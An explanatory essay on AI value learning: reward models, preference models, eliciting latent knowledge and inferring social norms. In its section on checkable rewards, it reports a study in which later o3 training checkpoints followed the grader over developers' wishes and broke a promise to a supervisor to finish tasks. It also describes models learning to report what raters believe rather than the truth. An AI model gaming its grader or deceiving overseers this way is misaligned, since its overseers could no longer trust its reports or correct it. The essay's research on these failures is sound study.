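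Suppose mentioning the grants lowers utility by 1 unit for each of the 80% of students who are richer and raises it by 20 for each of the others. Mentioning them then raises average utility by 3.2. But 80% of comparisons favour leaving the grants out, so the reward model scores that option 1.39 higher. Under the softmax model, more consistent choices imply a stronger preference, which makes sense for one person who sometimes slips. Here the inconsistency comes from two groups that want opposite things and each choose consistently. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

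A reward model learns to rank answers by the *Borda count*, an old voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Most raters prefer A to B, but A wins 60% of its comparisons overall while B wins 70%, because everyone prefers B to C. A reward model trained on all three pairs therefore scores B above A, while one trained without C scores A above B. The developers' choice of which answers to show raters can thus determine whether A or B scores higher, much as exposure affects what a recommender learns.

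Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. They tried this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, then tested the models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. A model that predicted ranges did so 13% of the time when the researchers ranked answers by the bottom of their range, and it was almost as good at judging helpfulness. Ranking answers this way makes sense when a serious objection from one group should block an answer, but for most questions it would give objectors too much power.

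### How the assumed model of preference changes the reward

Raters may also be judging something other than what the formula assumes, even if they all agree. Researchers usually assume that people comparing two sequences of actions prefer the one that collects more reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed that people instead consider *regret*, or how far a sequence falls short of the best possible from its starting point.

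For example, a van might be ten steps from its destination, with a reward of −1 for each step. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in another it drives two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. But the second van is now twelve steps away, so its whole trip will take at least fourteen steps instead of ten. Its regret is 4, and the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip.

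Knox and colleagues taught 50 people a delivery game of this kind and collected 1,812 comparisons. The regret model predicted these comparisons better, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for the usual model and 0.69 for guessing. With plenty of data, both models recovered rewards that led to nearly optimal driving, but with little data the regret model did so more often.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows that if people judge by regret but the researcher assumes they judge by total reward, the fitted "reward" is really the *advantage* of each action. An action's advantage is how much worse it is than the best one available. For a van driving to a destination, each step towards it gets 0 and each step away gets −2. A van that follows these numbers drives well, which may be why the usual assumption has worked in practice. But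 the numbers reflect the best route on the current roads rather than the goal itself. If a new bridge made the other direction quicker, steps that way would still get −2, and the van would be misled just as a British driver in France would be by a learned preference for the left.

The two models of preference agree when people compare two complete answers to the same question and the conversation ends there, but they can differ when it continues. A chatbot that asks a clarifying question has not yet provided anything useful, but a rater who thinks ahead may prefer that to a confident guess.

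### What is true and what people would believe

Raters can only reward what they can recognise. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues posed the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, or getting a model to report what it has worked out when people can't check. They imagined an AI guarding a diamond while people watch through a camera. If a thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the lens, the people watching would approve of a report that the diamond is safe, even though it is gone.

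A model could learn to report either what is true or what a person would believe after seeing the same evidence. When the evidence is reliable and raters judge it correctly, both give the same answers, so training can't favour one over the other. When raters make mistakes, training favours reporting what they believe. If raters are right about 95 questions in 100, a model that always reports the truth matches their judgement 95 times, while a model that perfectly predicts their beliefs matches it 100 times. More careful raters would narrow this gap, but the truthful model would never match them more often than the predictor.

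Predicting people's mistakes takes extra work because the model has to represent both the situation and how it looks to a person. A network of limited size might therefore learn to report the truth if mistakes were rare and irregular. Mistakes are easier to learn when they follow a simple pattern, and agreeing with whatever the user already believes is a very simple one.

### Training on results that a program can check

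For some tasks, developers can replace the rater with a program that checks the result, for example by running tests on code. This is like moving from imitating Go players to learning from who won, and it removes any reward for flattery or familiar phrasing that doesn't affect the result. But the rules of Go define winning, while tests check only a sample of what the user wanted, so a model may learn to pass the checks rather than do the task.

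In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tried to distinguish models that follow the grader from models that do what their developers intend. The two behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, so the researchers changed what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The styles were matters of convention, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither was better. If each copy used the style its grader supposedly preferred more often than the other copy did, the model was following the grader.

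They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents described a conflict between two of the other three, the results changed little during training, so the later versions had not simply become better at absorbing documents. The trend toward the grader was clear in two of the four main tests and uncertain in the other two.

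Another experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish the task only by using that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

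The documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting honesty in the first column and wanting the task finished in the second. The late version followed the grader in both. It was more honest than the early version when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so a test of honesty alone could have made it look better.

These were unfinished versions of one model, and the results don't show how the released o3 would behave. Reading the documents made the early version break fewer promises regardless of which preferences the documents described, probably because they drew attention to honesty. But a second experiment, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. In a different model, gpt-oss-120b, training that rewarded cheating on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points.

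Training on a wider range of tasks might not help. A model that correctly predicts its grader's judgments earns as much reward as one that pursues its developers' goals, so the scores do not favor the model with the developers' goals.

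## Learning values from behaviour that is partly convention

A system that learns from people's behaviour will pick up their conventions along with what they value. Even if it could tell the two apart perfectly, its developers would still have to decide whether it should follow the conventions, ignore them, or treat them as clues to something else.

### What the system should aim at

One answer is that conventions are only means to an end. Under Lewis's definition, people prefer to follow a convention provided that others do. A system should therefore learn the goal behind the behaviour and treat the convention as a fact about its surroundings, just as a driver avoids collisions by keeping left in Britain and right in France. If the system can't work out the goal, it could follow human practice by default and depart from it only when the payoff is sufficiently higher, like the Diplomacy programs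 that were penalised for departing from human play.

This suits only behaviour that depends on what others do. According to *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance*, Bicchieri holds that whether people follow a social norm depends on what others who matter to them do or approve of, while moral norms are often considered unconditional. Someone who keeps promises even among people who break them isn't following a convention, and a system that learned to break promises in such company would have misunderstood that person.

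Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that norms are a better target for alignment than preferences, which change over time and are shaped partly by norms. When raters compare chatbot answers, they usually judge how helpful or harmless each answer is, so they are applying a standard for assistants rather than reporting what they want for themselves. Tan and colleagues would align each AI system with standards for its role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should avoid harmful language.

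They want standards that nobody affected could reasonably reject, rather than whatever norms people's behaviour shows, and they note that many social norms are oppressive. In one example, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, but copyright holders might still deserve a veto. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) takes a similar view. It treats fair agreement as the ideal and proposes approximations that need fewer resources for when resources are limited.

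Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, also start from norms but expect less agreement. They think people can have disagreements about values that no argument would resolve, and still live together because norms, courts and other institutions keep those disagreements under control. They conclude that an AI system should learn what is appropriate in each setting, which differs between a comedy-writing assistant and a customer-service representative.

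Others would treat behaviour only as evidence of what people would endorse on reflection. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that AI aim for what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up farther together. Leibo and colleagues object that this treats every moral disagreement as a kind of misunderstanding. In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, as they describe it, religious fundamentalists and an atheist reason their way to agreeing that neither side should use a superintelligent AI to impose its morality, but real fundamentalists and atheists might not agree.

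Tan and colleagues raise a more practical objection, that it is far from clear how to implement such an ideal. But their own proposal has a version of the same problem. Where people haven't reached an agreement, they suggest using the norms people *would* agree to, which behaviour doesn't show directly either.

### Arrows, roads and office chores

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) describes a seemingly harmless custom among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a fire and keep the arrows warm. In one season they carried 402 arrows on nine trips and used nine of them. One man makes much longer arrows with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

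A system that learned only what makes an arrow fly would leave out the dark feathers the Awá use and offend the village. A system that treated conventions as means to its goals would keep the dark feathers as long as those goals included getting on with the neighbours. A system that aimed to follow local norms would keep them too. A system that aimed to do what people would endorse on reflection would probably also keep them, because the Awá presumably know that a bright-feathered arrow works, and the colours have religious meaning for them. The last three approaches differ mainly in what they would recommend if the rest of the village took up bright feathers.

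For a useful convention such as keeping left, all the approaches again lead to the same advice for a single driver. They differ on whether the country should switch sides. Negotiation and reflection can both address that question directly, but treating conventions as means doesn't.

The approaches differ more sharply when a norm is unjust. Leibo and colleagues cite research by Babcock and others showing that women volunteer for unrewarding tasks, are asked to do them, and agree to do them more often than men. Suppose an office assistant learns from past records how to allocate such tasks. If it imitates the records, it gives more of the tasks to women. If it treats the norm as a means to getting the work done, it may do the same, because women refuse less often. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that appropriate behaviour can be unfair, and that people once considered slavery appropriate.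 Their theory helps explain why such norms last, but it gives the assistant little reason to depart from one before the community changes it.

Negotiated standards would do better here if women took part in the negotiation and could refuse a bad deal. Reflective endorsement gives the clearest objection, since few people would defend the allocation once they saw the figures. But both objections come from something the office records don't contain.

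### Rules that seem pointless

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule *silly* if one person's compliance brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, and *important* if it does. They stress that silly rules can mean a great deal to the people who follow them. This distinction doesn't exactly match the one between convention and value, because an important rule can also be partly conventional. Keeping left is important because breaking the rule injures people, but the choice of left is arbitrary.

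One study used simulations to examine why groups have silly rules. Each group had 100 members, some of whom always punished rule-breakers while the rest never did. When a situation involved an important rule, a member gained 1 if the bystander was a punisher and lost 1 if not, so staying in the group was worthwhile only if more than half the members were punishers. Members had to estimate this share from the bystanders they met, and those who left could not return.

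Suppose 60% of a group's members are punishers, but something has shaken the members' confidence in that figure, leaving each with only as much evidence as two past meetings would provide (1.2 with punishers and 0.8 with non-punishers). Meeting one non-punisher then lowers a member's estimate from 60% to 1.2/3, or 40%, which may be enough to make them leave a group worth staying in. A silly rule gives members another chance to see whether bystanders punish, and the only thing at stake is a small burden on the punishers.

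When nine in ten interactions involved silly rules and this cost was low, about 75% of shaken groups survived for 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules that survived had first lost most of their members. When only 40% of members were punishers, so that leaving was the right decision, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner. But when members already had a good estimate of the share of punishers, silly rules only added costs.

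In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) found a different benefit. They trained populations of 12 neural networks to collect berries, with eight playing at a time. A berry was worth 4 points, but one colour was poisonous, and eating it cut the value of later berries to 1 point after 100 steps. Players could also zap each other, in which case the attacker lost 20 points and the target lost 35. In some populations, eating the poisonous berry marked a player, and anyone who zapped a marked player gained 15 points. In others, eating one harmless kind of berry had the same effect.

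Without any rule, the networks never learned to avoid the poison, because the harm came too long after the meal. They did learn to avoid it with the useful rule, whether or not there was also a pointless one. Midway through training, populations with both rules earned more than those with only the useful one. The difference was significant in three of ten training periods, or two after correction for multiple comparisons. The pointless rule gave the networks more practice at punishing, a skill that applies to any rule, and better punishment taught them to avoid the poison sooner. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, a 2020 version of the study, the benefit tended to be larger when the poison was harder to identify, though not consistently.

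A system that discarded every custom with no visible purpose could therefore do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether large numbers of machines, such as self-driving cars, that ignore silly rules would make it harder for people to judge how well the important rules are being upheld. But neither simulation shows that any real custom has these benefits. The researchers supplied the rules in both, and banning a different harmless berry would have given just as much practice.

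A system also shouldn't treat every rule as equally important. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that if following all the rules becomes too burdensome, the system should compromise on the silly ones first.

### Inferring norms and desires together

*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) gives the example of a visitor to a foreign cafeteria who sees someone carry a tray to a distant rack. The person may like returning trays, or may be following a norm. A learner can distinguish norms from personal wishes by using the fact that a norm affects everyone in a place, while wishes vary from person to person.

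Suppose the visitor thinks there is a 50% chance of a norm, and that people return their trays 80% of the time if there is a norm and 30% if there isn't. One returned tray raises the probability of a norm to 8/11, or 73%. If the next person leaves a tray on the table, the probability falls to 43%. Then a third person tells the second off. If that happens 40% of the time where there is a norm and 5% where there isn't, the probability rises to 86%.

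Tan and Ong asked 200 people in the United States to make judgements of this kind about trays and litter. The participants followed the same pattern. Their belief in a norm fell after a violation and recovered when somebody objected. For litter, models that included both norms and desires correlated with people's judgements at 0.83 to 0.93, compared with 0.77 for desires alone and 0.46 for norms alone. For trays, desires alone did about as well as one of the combined models (0.94), so that scenario is weaker evidence that people consider both.

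The method can mistake a shared taste for a norm because it leaves out what Manski calls correlated effects. If ten people in a row return their trays, the calculation above favours a norm by about 18,000 to 1, even if they all just like a tidy room.

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, tried norm inference in a simulated world with apple trees and a river that needs cleaning. Each agent maximises

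own reward − cost of the norms it breaks.

The learner took the rewards as given and inferred only the norms, which is easier than inferring both. If both were unknown, a personal dislike of an action and a norm against it could explain the same behaviour equally well.

The learner watched three experienced agents follow five norms, and had 68 candidate norms to choose from. After 300 steps it had learned 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it believed in were real, which works out at roughly four real norms and nine false ones. One false norm it learned was that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty. The others kept the river cleaner than that, so it never saw anyone move in those conditions. It was also unsure whether farmers had to pay the cleaner. This was a real norm, but farmers often failed to follow it because they had to chase the cleaner around the map.

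Oldenburg and Tan put three learners together with no norms to copy, and the learners still came to believe in a shared set of norms, many of which served no purpose. A system that mistakes accidental patterns in behaviour for rules can therefore help turn them into conventions if others learn from it.

*Reading the Room* (2026) tests whether language models can infer 48 arbitrary norms from interactions in a community. Some of the norms are adapted from instructions, such as an instruction to write more than 400 words. Because the norms are new, a model that follows them must have learned them from the community and not from its training data.

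### A test across societies

A researcher can extend the comparison of two isolated towns to any number of societies. Suppose people everywhere face the same two options, and *k* societies with no contact have each settled on one. If one option is better and people can tell, all the societies choose it. If the options are equally good and each society settles on one by chance, the probability that all *k* agree is

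2 × (1/2)^*k* = 1/2^(*k*−1).

Unanimity among *k* societies therefore favours shared value over arbitrary convention by 2^(*k*−1) to 1, or 16 to 1 for five societies. The researcher still has to multiply this ratio by the odds they gave shared value beforehand. If only one practice in five reflects shared value, the prior odds are 1 to 4, and unanimity among five societies raises the probability of shared value from 20% to 80%.

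The evidence is weaker if societies don't always choose the better option. If 90% of them do, unanimity among five is only about 9 times as likely under value as under convention, and a four-to-one split is almost equally likely under either. Agreement is stronger evidence of value when there are more options. Five societies choosing independently among ten equally good options would all agree only once in 10,000 times.

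Common ancestry weakens the test much more. Suppose all the societies descend from one, and each keeps the ancestral practice with probability *r* and otherwise settles on an option afresh, with even chances. Under arbitrary convention, each society then matches the ancestor with probability (1 + *r*)/2, and the probability that all agree is

((1 + *r*)/2)^*k* + ((1 − *r*)/2)^*k*.

The table shows how strongly unanimity favours shared value.

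| Chance of keeping the ancestral practice | Five societies | Twenty societies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 16 to 1 | about 524,000 to 1 |
| 50% | 4.2 to 1 | about 315 to 1 |
| 80% | 1.7 to 1 | 8.2 to 1 |
| 100% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

When the chance of keeping the practice is 80%, twenty related societies provide about as much evidence as four independent ones. Trade and travel also reduce the evidence each society adds, because a society may gain by matching the neighbours it deals with.

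A practice can be universal among independent societies and still be a convention, if something draws each of them to the same option. Friends who get separated in a city, for example, may all go to the same famous landmark. When one option stands out like this, societies are likely to agree whether the practice is a convention or reflects the world's rules, so their agreement can't help distinguish the two.

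Variation between societies doesn't prove that a practice is arbitrary. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that important rules are likely to vary only when there is a cause, while silly rules can vary for any reason or none. The rule about which side of the road to drive on is an exception, since it is important and varies anyway. Causes can also be hard to see. Köster and colleagues describe Latin American groups who add ash to the pot when they cook maize. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a potentially fatal disease. The custom isn't arbitrary just because societies that eat little maize lack it.

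The test also doesn't show whose goals a practice serves. If several societies with no contact had each adopted slavery, it would not count as arbitrary under the test. That could well be correct, because slavery served the slave owners, who were the ones who chose it.

### Sanctions, reasons and changes of rule

Sanctions help distinguish a norm from a shared taste, as the scolding in the cafeteria did, but they don't show that the norm matters for anything else. The networks in Köster and colleagues' study learned to punish players for eating harmless berries as well as poisonous ones. Leibo and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Michael Walzer, say that people feel violations of the more contingent parts of their morality as strongly as violations of the parts other cultures may share.

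Some disapproval may not reflect a rule. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that much enforcement is a simple reaction in which unfamiliar behaviour makes people feel bad, and they are then less friendly to whoever did it. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* points out that the rules about how to punish also vary between societies, so a lack of punishment can mislead too. Where people never confront strangers, silence after a violation is weak evidence about whether a norm exists.

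The reasons people give can show what a practice is for, but people often don't know why they do it. Those who add ash to maize generally say only that it is their tradition. A system that discounted every practice without a good explanation would drop the ash and keep customs that people explain more elaborately. Asking people whether they would continue a practice if everyone else stopped may be more useful.

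A change of rule tests whether people value a practice for its own sake or follow it because others do. If traffic switches sides and drivers follow within a day, they didn't care about the old side for its own sake. If people stick to an old practice after others have dropped it, they may value it regardless of what others do, though they may also be acting from habit or not have heard about the change. It also matters whose behaviour changes. If an office starts to assign dull tasks by rota and women stop volunteering for extra ones, their earlier willingness probably reflected pressure more than preference.

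A learning system has to detect such changes itself. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that a system trained on examples of good behaviour, such as children's stories, may keep outdated norms going. Dates in the training data would help, as they did for the Go network that can predict the moves played in a given year.

An assistant that relies on its record of a user's past values may also make the user's values change more slowly. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model this with three quantities: the values *E* that would best suit current conditions, the user's values *V*, and the assistant's model *M* of the user's values. At each step, *M* moves a fraction λ of the way towards *V*. Learning from experience moves *V* a fraction *w* of the way towards *E*, but the assistant's influence also moves *V* a fraction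 α of the way towards *M*.

Suppose conditions change steadily by *v* per step, and leave out random variation and differences between users. Once everything moves at the same speed, *M* trails *V* by *v*/λ, and *V* trails *E* by

(*v*/*w*)(1 + α/λ).

Without the assistant's influence (α = 0), the user's lag is *v*/*w*. When α is 0.2, the lag is 2*v*/*w* if the assistant updates quickly (λ = 0.2) and 11*v*/*w* if it updates slowly (λ = 0.02).

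The user might not notice, because in this model people rely on an assistant more when it agrees with them, whether or not either has adapted to current conditions. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. The model assumes that some set of values suits current conditions best, but it leaves open whether people ought to adapt to those conditions. Someone who keeps their old values in a society that is becoming more unjust would count as lagging behind.
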